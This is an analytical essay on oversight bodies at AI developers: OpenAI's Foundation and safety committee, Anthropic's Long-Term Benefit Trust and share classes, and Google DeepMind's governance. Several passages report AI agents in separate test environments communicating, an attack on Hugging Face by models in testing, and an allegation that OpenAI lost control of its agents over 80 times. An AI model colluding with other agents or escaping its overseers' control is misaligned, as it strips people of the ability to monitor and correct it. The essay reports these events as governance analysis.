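The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special shares, called Class N, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't call that power "sole", so others may be able to remove them too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or alter its charter in ways that would specifically harm the Class N shareholder. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up those shares.

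The most unusual term requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance interests. Suppose a delay would cost shareholders $10 billion and spare the public a small risk. Directors who were balancing interests could decide that the risk was too small to justify the cost, but OpenAI Group's directors would have to ignore the cost.

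This is a lot for investors to accept, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a director was obeying the rule. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI has described broad release as one of the better ways to make AI safe. A director who wanted the revenue could therefore vote for a release and give a reason that concerned only the mission. Although the rule bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests, it would still let another director argue that OpenAI must stay ahead, out of a sincere belief that humanity would be worse off if a careless rival took the lead.

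The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, reviews how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards and halt a release even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own safety framework would permit it. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. The chair must also receive the information the company's directors regularly get and any other safety information they are given.

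Several other terms are meant to make these powers usable:

- Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in its rights or a move out of the state. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority.
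- Senior company managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's statute requires.

Bonta would have three weeks' notice to study a change of control and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but he could not veto the change. To stop it, he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. He kept some leverage, because his promise not to object to the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's written consent.

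OpenAI must also keep publishing its 2018 Charter, but the agreements add no procedure for keeping its promise to help a careful rival.

Critics have made much of the removal of "safely" from the mission statement on OpenAI's 2024 tax form. The article in The Conversation, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, pointed out that the previous year's form had described AI that "safely benefits humanity". Jesse Fried, the Harvard critic of mission guardians, thinks the deletion matters little, and the agreements support his view. They preserve the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice still describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI. The deletion didn't reduce the committee's powers or loosen the directors' duty.

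### What happened to the nonprofit's money

In the restructuring, the nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above investors' caps in exchange for a 26% stake. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes.

Let V be all the value OpenAI ever produces for its owners, and let C be the total that investors and employees could claim before reaching their caps. Under the old rule the nonprofit gets V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. Under the new one it gets 0.26V. The old rule is better for it when

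V − C > 0.26V, which is the same as V > C/0.74.

If capped claims came to $370 billion, a hypothetical figure, the break-even point would be $500 billion, roughly what OpenAI was worth when it restructured.

| Total value (V) | Nonprofit's share, old rule | Nonprofit's share, 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $630 billion | $260 billion |
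| $5 trillion | $4.63 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit's stake protects it if OpenAI does only moderately well. But if OpenAI succeeds as its founders hoped, the nonprofit would get far less than it would have under the old cap on investors' returns. The cap was designed for that outcome, in which AGI would otherwise make a few investors richer than anyone has ever been.

The calculation treats many years of profits as one sum and assumes that everyone else is paid before the nonprofit gets anything. It also ignores any extra shares the Foundation might later receive and any dilution of its stake. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, estimates that the stake may have fallen to 22.3% in March 2026, when OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That would make the stake worth about $190 billion and lower the break-even point in this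 example to about $476 billion.

The biggest simplification is that V stays the same under both rules. OpenAI could argue that investors would not have paid for its computers with a cap in place, so the nonprofit accepted a smaller share of a more valuable company. In the example, a 26% stake in $1 trillion is worth $260 billion, and under the old rule the nonprofit would have received as much from a company worth $630 billion. Removing the cap would therefore have to make OpenAI about 59% more valuable for the nonprofit to break even. That is possible, given that the late-2024 investors could have demanded their money back, but OpenAI would need to show that removing the cap raised its value that much.

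The Foundation gained wealth that it can use sooner. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI set up its for-profit arm. It made only $7.6 million in grants in 2024. In March 2026 the Foundation promised at least $1 billion over the following year for causes such as health research and helping people whose jobs AI affects. It had committed $25 billion in October 2025 without saying when it would spend the money.

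Not For Private Gain objects that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth, while the law would require a private foundation to spend 5% a year, or $9.5 billion on a stake of $190 billion. This is a bit unfair to an organisation that hired its first full-time staff in March and holds most of its wealth in unlisted shares. But the objection is stronger if AGI is as close as Altman thinks, because money meant to prepare people for AGI is most useful before it arrives. In August 2026, he said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

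The Foundation's stake could also shrink for political reasons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their equity, but did not clarify whether its own contribution would come from new or existing shares. If the Foundation had to supply all of it, it would lose shares worth about $43 billion at the March valuation.

### The committee's first year

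Most of what the public knows about the Safety and Security Committee comes from Musk's lawsuit. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had delayed other models by asking for more data before its final review and had met no pushback.

This is the best evidence so far that a mission guardian at an AI developer has used its power and prevailed. Kolter was under oath, and his account is specific enough that colleagues could contradict it. But the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes doesn't identify the models or give the dates or length of the delays. Since the committee's authority goes back to September 2024, one or both delays could have come before the restructuring. The absence of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee,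 or that the delays were too short to matter much. In 2023, the directors met resistance only when they made a decision that investors and employees badly wanted to reverse.

The committee also has to know what is happening. Its chair receives the safety information that managers give the company's directors, so he may not hear about something if managers don't tell the directors. As early as May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed AI agents from separate test environments communicating. Nobody outside the company knows whether the staff told the committee. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. That review is useful, but the committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, because the models were still in testing. Its broader approval right might have covered the tests, depending on what the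 contract counts as a matter of "safety and security", but OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

Even a well-informed committee would need help to judge the evidence. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had anyone working full-time on overseeing the company, though it had hired several people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The coalition infers from this that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten that the Foundation is also supposed to oversee the company. That may read too much into his answer, because he was asked about staff for safety research, but his description leaves out the committee.

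The coalition rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to supply staff and resources. This is hard to judge without knowing what the Foundation has asked for. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what the Foundation reasonably needs, and the company has to pay for it. If the committee has no staff of its own, that is most likely because the Foundation's directors haven't insisted on it. The Foundation is worth nearly $200 billion and could also hire engineers itself.

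### Two boards with mostly the same people

Until September 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI that month for not having named a second, shortly before the OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was joining its board. Christiano does not sit on the company's board, so two of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve only the nonprofit.

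The Delaware terms require two such directors, so Christiano's arrival satisfies them. California's wording is slightly odd. It calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, which, read literally, could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign publication from October 2026, accepts that Christiano meets the requirement, although it suggests that OpenAI chose him for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but OpenAI probably would not have picked someone known for warning about AI if it wanted a quiet director.

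Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, which the Foundation has the power to dismiss. If all eleven vote and a simple majority decides, the two who serve only on the nonprofit's board would need four of the nine to vote to remove their colleagues, and possibly themselves, from the company's board. The outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 needed only one insider to join them.

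The overlap matters less when the subject is clearly safety, because the committee can stop a release without a vote of the full board, and directors must put the mission first on safety matters whichever board they are sitting on. It matters more when it is unclear whether a question is about safety. A contract for more computing power affects how fast OpenAI can train its next model, even though it looks like an ordinary business decision. The same nine people make that decision for the company and supervise it for the charity.

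Many of them also have business interests connected with OpenAI. By the count of Not For Private Gain, these include six of the nine:

| Director | Connection with OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in partners and suppliers, including the energy company Helion |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large customer |
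| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |

These connections are very unequal. A bank that pays for ChatGPT gains little from an early release and could suffer from an unreliable model, so Vélez and Vince have no obvious motive to hurry. Altman, by contrast, could profit from OpenAI's growth even without owning its shares. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts his stake in Helion at about $1.7 billion and reports that OpenAI has been in talks to buy Helion's power. It also describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all personally held shares in Cerebras.

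The paper calls this "a pattern of self-dealing", but the holdings alone don't prove that. OpenAI needs chips and electricity, and directors with a conflict can disclose it and stay out of the vote. An outsider would want to know whether they did. The agreements require OpenAI to have conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but they let that board decide who counts as independent. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board could meet the requirement while counting every director who is a customer or business partner as independent.

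### What courts and attorneys general have done

Musk, who had helped to fund OpenAI as a charity, claimed in *Musk v. Altman* that Altman and others had betrayed its mission in pursuit of profit. In the spring of 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI followed its mission, and it gives later courts little guidance on what a charity that controls an AI company must do. The trial's lasting contribution is probably the testimony, without which nobody outside OpenAI would have heard of the committee's two delays.

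The annual report should have made such things public without a lawsuit. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had published no such report by September 2026. The first was expected around late October, a year after the restructuring. Reporters who covered OpenAI's finances and legal troubles in mid-November didn't mention one, which is only weak evidence that it was late. The coalition had asked OpenAI to explain in the report when the committee had intervened, what staff the committee had, and how managers informed it of incidents.

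Bonta has been the more active of the two attorneys general, at least in public. In May 2026, the campaign coalition EyesOnOpenAI urged him to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Teri Olle, one of its members, said in a statement from the Economic Security Project that he "needs to step in". After the Hugging Face attack, he opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco.

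In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It claims OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls unsafe, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

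Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could have used against a developer with no nonprofit. The memorandum already entitled his office to regular meetings and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. If, as his office alleges, he still needed subpoenas and received mostly public material and redacted messages in reply, the agreement gave him much less insight than it seemed to. He also sued the Foundation, which was supposed to restrain the company and now has to defend itself alongside it.

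Other states have intervened without relying on the agreements. Fifteen demanded more transparency after the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and by November at least eight were suing over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. Jennings promised in 2025 to hold OpenAI accountable, "including and especially" on safety. Any meetings she has with the company are private.

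### What a stock market listing would change

CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI confidentially filed for an initial public offering in June 2026. Altman said in September that it would be the wrong time to list, partly because of safety concerns, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *Przychód OpenAI o niemal 20 mld dolarów mniejszy, niż oczekiwano*. By November the company was aiming to list in 2027. Meanwhile, it was completing a private funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

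A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. Buyers of ordinary shares would not gain the right to appoint directors, which belongs to the Class N shares. OpenAI would generally need the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that could vote for directors, except for some shares issued in acquisitions. Any charter amendment that removed the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors would also require 21 days' notice to California.

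But the Foundation can consent to such changes, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board that would request them. Those directors would be under pressure to agree if investors demanded the changes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts the company's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, which is more than its revenue. With losses that large, the company has to keep raising money, and the terms investors got in late 2024 show what they can demand in return.

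The Foundation's own wealth would also weigh against halting a release. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a stake of 22.3% would be worth about $279 billion, before any dilution from the new round. If the committee halted an important release and the shares fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $28 billion on paper, 28 times what it promised to give away in its first year of large grants. The safety rule would require the directors to ignore that loss even as they watched the share price fall in real time, which no OpenAI director has had to do before.

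But listing might make the committee easier to check. A public company has to tell investors about serious risks to its business, and a committee that can stop the sale of its main product is one of them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract would survive the offering. The prospectus will have to describe who controls the company, so it should at least show whether the Class N rights have changed.

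## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, beginning a test of how well its Long-Term Benefit Trust can protect the company's mission when the public can buy shares. The Trust can elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trustees own nothing that gains value when Anthropic does well. The body that guards OpenAI's mission has not yet faced this test, because the public cannot yet buy shares in OpenAI.

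TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't. His answer would reassure investors more than people worried about the risks of Anthropic's models.

### A stockholder with nothing to gain

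Anthropic explained in 2023 that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how its decisions affect them, but the general public can't. It therefore gave some of a stockholder's powers to people who would also represent the public's interests.

The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it is set up to serve a goal. Its goal is the same as Anthropic's, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, such as the children of a family, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them.

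An early version of the Trust appeared in Anthropic's investment documents in 2021 as the "Long-Term Benefit Committee". In 2023 the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds and which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The company must also notify the trustees before taking certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

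The trust is meant to have five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. Each serves for one year at a time, which makes it easy to replace a trustee who neglects the job, but also one who keeps disagreeing with the others. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, as saying that relying on five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

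Anthropic wanted the trustees to prepare the company for extreme events, for example by making sure its leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. It didn't expect them to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy.

### A majority for about a month

Anthropic increased the Trust's power in stages so that it could correct mistakes in an experimental structure while the company was small. In September 2023, it promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, to the board, and that Trust-appointed directors now held a majority.

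Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked whether Anthropic had really kept its promise and answered "Kinda". The count depends on knowing who appointed each director. Anthropic's announcement about another director, Chris Liddell, did not say that the Trust had chosen him, so loops had to work it out by elimination.

The majority didn't last long. In May 2026 Jay Kreps resigned from one of the Trust's four seats, and by 7 October the trustees had not replaced him. That left six directors:

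- Reed Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, whom the Trust had elected
- Dario and Daniela Amodei, whom the common shareholders had elected
- Yasmin Razavi, whom investors with preferred shares had elected

If the two halves of the board disagreed, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably would have one in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion normally fails, so the Trust's three directors could not have dismissed him without a fourth vote or an abstention.

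The trustees may have had good reasons for taking their time, since a suitable director for a company like this is hard to find, but the delay came at a bad time. Anthropic was planning its listing during those months, and The Straits Times reported in September that draft terms gave its founders 50.1% of general shareholder votes. While the company was deciding who would share power with the trustees, they lacked a working majority on the board, which they could have restored by filling one seat.

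### What the trustees know about AI

The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who ran global health and development charities; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano was the only one who worked mainly on technical AI safety research. He has since left the Trust and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

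Shah was chairing the Trust in October 2026. Anthropic announced that year that it had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee. A former central banker has experience making unpopular decisions while powerful people demand faster growth, which is useful for this job, but he is less likely to notice a badly designed model test. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded on his blog, thezvi, that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

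Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Narasimhan and Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, according to a Reuters report on the prospectus carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Narasimhan's experience running a drug company is decent preparation for weighing uncertain test results against the downsides of delay. But neither man is an AI researcher, whereas a professor of machine learning chairs the equivalent committee at OpenAI.

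OpenAI's committee also has a published power to halt a release. Frazier said he had not seen an explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for managers to defer to the board on decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model. The board oversees the chief executive and can replace him, so he has reason to heed it. But if managers decide which releases to tell the board about, it may learn of a dangerous one too late to stop it.

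### What the listing changed

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised in a listing. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97.

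The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October describes five classes of stock, which separate the right to vote from the right to profit:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, employees, investors and the public | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
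| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Amazon and Google are among the partners with Class N shares, so their investments don't give them votes for directors, although Anthropic still depends on both for computing power. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that each had a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

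According to Financial Express, each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, the company that holds the Class F share, and a majority decides how to use the share. Four of the seven founders can therefore fill the three board seats that don't belong to the Trust, even if the other three and every public shareholder oppose them. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares filled one of those seats, which Anthropic had created in 2023 so that investors would always have a representative on the board.

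The founders' voting power also doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic told investors that issuing more shares would not dilute that power. The company warned that the interests of the Trust, the founders and other shareholders may differ.

The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements meant to protect shareholders, such as having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. This is odd given that the exemption rests on the power of independent trustees, and Anthropic uses it to give an executive more influence over the board. The practical effect may be small, because the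 trustees decide who fills the four board seats they control.

The directors in those seats can also have a financial stake in the company, even though the trustees can't. Financial Express lists 9,410 shares for Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director. They were worth about $900,000 after the first day of trading, which is very little to a billionaire. A charitable fund he set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, and Liddell had a proposed purchase of $3 million. In 2023 Anthropic itself listed payment in shares among the things that make directors favour stockholders, though nothing here suggests that either man would risk a disaster for money.

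### Who could end the Trust

The "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter admire is a set of "failsafe" provisions that let a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said in 2023 that the required supermajority would increase as the Trust gained power.

Accounts differ on the current rule for overriding the Trust. The Financial Times has reported a threshold of 85%, while Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. loops found no override in the certificate of incorporation in force in early October 2026, which allowed the Trust's stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the trustees agreed. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

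The older rules suggest how the reports could be consistent. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), an entry that software checks automatically, amending the Trust before November 2025 required either 75% of certain stockholder votes or majorities of both the founders and the preferred stock. An increase from 75% to 85% would match what Anthropic said in 2023 about rising supermajorities. If the second route still exists and employees have replaced the preferred stockholders in it, Mowshowitz could also be right. The Class E shares make this plausible, because Anthropic is unlikely to have created a class that votes only on limited matters unless it wanted employees to have a separate say on something important. This remains an inference until Anthropic publishes the agreement.

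The answer for the first route depends on which votes count. After the offering, each founder's own shares carry about 1.6% of all general votes, or 11.2% for all seven founders. The Class F share brings their total to 61.3%. If only Class A shares count, the founders have about 3.2% each, or 22.4% together.

| Votes that count | Founders | Everyone else | Could everyone else reach 75%? | Could everyone else reach 85%? |
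|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A and Class F | 61.3% | 38.7% | No | No |
| Class A only | 22.4% | 77.6% | Yes, if about 97% of their votes agree | No |

On either count, outside investors could not reach an 85% threshold for ending the Trust if the founders wanted to keep it. Gioino's warning that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission therefore looks overstated now that the company is listed.

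The founders could not reach 85% alone either. They would need another 23.7 percentage points if the Class F share counts, which is about 61% of everyone else's votes, or about 81% of those votes if it doesn't. Employees might supply some of them, but the founders would probably also need large investors, and campaigning for their votes would be public. A separate vote of founders and employees would be much easier to win.

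That route would also change the answer to the question Israel kept hearing in 2023. With all four of its seats filled, the Trust's directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Amodei. Employees at OpenAI reversed a similar decision by threatening to leave, but if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees and founders could instead vote to take away the Trust's power.

It is hard to predict how the employees would vote. Mowshowitz writes that their Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. If two engineers each owned 10,000 shares, and one had pledged 8,000 and the other 2,000, the first would have about four times as many votes but keep a quarter as many shares. This gives more votes to people who stand to gain less personally from a high share price. But they may still care how much their donations are worth, and the directors of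 the OpenAI Foundation might have a similar motive.

### What the Trust has done

Outsiders can see that the Trust has elected directors, but anything else it has done is much harder to establish. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as an opaque body that can block important company decisions under provisions Anthropic has not disclosed. This power may be a separate right in one of the unpublished agreements, or it may just mean that the trustees get advance notice of a decision and can ask the directors they elected to vote against it.

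The trustees are said to have encouraged the limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, which is the best candidate for an important intervention by the Trust. If they did, they influenced a costly decision before it was too late, which is what the Trust is for. But Amodei cites the decision in his company's defence, so he may well have made it without their encouragement. Minutes of the trustees' discussions, or sworn testimony like that about the two delays at OpenAI, would help to show whether the trustees affected the decision.

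Besides the unpublished trust agreement, loops found references to an unpublished voting agreement, apparently with the Trust as a party. It might contain nothing important, or it might restrict whom the trustees can appoint. A separate agreement on investors' rights was also secret in early October. It is strange to keep these agreements from the public when the trustees are supposed to protect its interests, and publishing them would not reveal anything about how Anthropic builds its models.

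### Should anyone be able to remove the trustees?

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for making the Trust removable. It called the Trust an experiment and said people rarely get something like this right on the first try. Five trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or misunderstand the technology, and a company that could never replace them would have to live with their mistakes. Investors may also be more willing to fund a company if they know the Trust can be removed.

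The argument is strongest when removal requires broad agreement among people with different interests. If the directors chosen by the trustees stopped a release because of a test result that almost every independent expert considered meaningless, founders, employees, pension funds and technology companies might all conclude that the trustees had made a bad mistake. An 85% vote would be good evidence of that mistake.

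A vote by founders and employees alone would be much weaker evidence. The founders manage the company whose models the Trust is supposed to restrain, and the employees work for them. Fried and Reiter wanted investors to hold the kill switch. If managers and staff can use it without the investors, the people being supervised can dismiss their supervisors. Trustees who know this may save their objections for a crisis, when they will have had little practice using their power.

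The Trust should therefore be removable, but not by the people it is most likely to disagree with alone. Anthropic could achieve this by also requiring the consent of most independent shareholders. People who want higher profits would still have some influence, but they would need the founders' agreement, which is a better safeguard than relying on either group.

### Whose mission the founders protect

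The founders' control protects Anthropic from some of the pressures that weaken other companies' safeguards. A bidder who bought every Class A share on the market would still have less than half of the general votes, so shareholders could not easily sell the company to an unscrupulous buyer, as they do in Hart and Zingales's scenario. The founders have also worked together for years, and none of them controls the company alone. The Straits Times contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

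With the money from its listing, Anthropic could also survive a long delay to one model without asking investors for more. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* estimates that it will receive about $79.4 billion from the offering. The total is about three times the $69.8 billion that The Tech Portal says it owes within 12 months under its contracts for computing and other purchases. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure".

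This freedom won't last forever, because Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, more than four times that cash. Its founders also have a personal financial stake in the share price. If a delay cut the price by 10% from its first-day close, Dario Amodei's stake would lose about $2.3 billion on paper, including about $460 million from shares he hasn't pledged to charity. Most of the founders' shares are locked up for up to a year, so they can't avoid such a loss by selling those shares before they announce a delay.

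The seven founders are also somewhat less independent of one another than their seven separate votes suggest. All of them work at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei is chief executive. Tom Brown, for example, is in charge of computing, and Jared Kaplan is in charge of science. Some of the founders have known Amodei for more than a decade. They may well argue with him, but old friends who run a company together are likely to share its ideals and miss the same problems.

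The founders could have protected Anthropic from a takeover by public investors just as well by giving the Class F share to the Trust, without keeping so much power for themselves. They could reply that part-time trustees with little technical knowledge should not run an AI company alone, and that OpenAI's crisis showed what can happen when outside directors act on poor information. That is a sensible reason to keep some power, but it also implies that the founders don't fully trust the body they created to oversee them.

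Founder control protects the mission from investors as long as the founders remain committed to it. Only the Trust could protect the mission from the founders. To do that, it would need all four of its directors in place, enough expertise to challenge the company's scientists, and a removal rule that the founders and their staff can't use by themselves.

When enough founders leave, the Class F share will lapse, and the employees' Class E shares will lapse with it. The Trust will still choose a majority of the directors, and ordinary shareholders will choose the rest. According to The Standard, the board will also split into three groups, elected in different years for three-year terms. With seven directors, a hostile buyer would need to win at least two annual elections to replace a majority. This protection mostly matters if the Trust no longer exists, because nobody else can win a majority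 while the Trust elects four of the seven. Even if Anthropic's stock ended up with someone who did not share its mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, though these leave them a lot of discretion.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks this will happen well after the time when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If he is right about the timing, the founders will still hold their 50.1% when the company makes the decisions it created the Trust for.

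## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

If mission guardians make AI developers more careful, companies without one should behave worse when safety and profit conflict. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no such guardian. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for an independent structure without getting one, and xAI dropped the legal duty to the public that it began with.

### Google DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised to set up an ethics board, and co-founder Demis Hassabis sold on the understanding that the technology would not be used in weapons. DeepMind's managers later negotiated for more autonomy because they didn't think a single company should control the powerful AI it was researching, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out and a legal form used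 by nonprofits among the managers' proposals. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind's founders asked for independence after they had sold the company, when Alphabet had little reason to grant it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set up oversight bodies while they still controlled their organisations, so later investors had to accept those bodies or not invest.

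In 2019 Google appointed an external council on AI ethics and dissolved it about a week later, after employees objected to one of the members. The council could only have given advice, so dissolving it removed no real check on Google's power, but the episode showed how easily a company can end a body that exists only because the company wants it.

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted longer. Google made it in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense contract that the company then didn't renew, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reports that Google's published principles included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". Google removed the list, which had also ruled out some kinds of surveillance, on 4 February 2025.

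Google explained the new principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, which Hassabis co-signed. The post cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, but didn't mention the promises Google had dropped. Alex Turner, a researcher who has since resigned from Google, says he tried and failed to stop the company from letting the Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons.

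Helping an elected government with defence isn't necessarily irresponsible, and people who object to private companies setting terms for governments might prefer it. But the promise lasted only as long as Google's managers wanted to keep it. Human Rights Watch (2025) points out that employees had at least been able to cite the old principles when they objected to a project.

Google's managers also decide which models to release. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, considers the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. The council may help directors learn about a problem early, but it can only make recommendations. All of these people ultimately answer to Alphabet's shareholders, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin,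 have long held a majority of the shareholder votes.

Outsiders can check Google's models better than they can check its decisions. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research, but none of them could have stopped the release. Google also published its reasons for considering the model safe to release.

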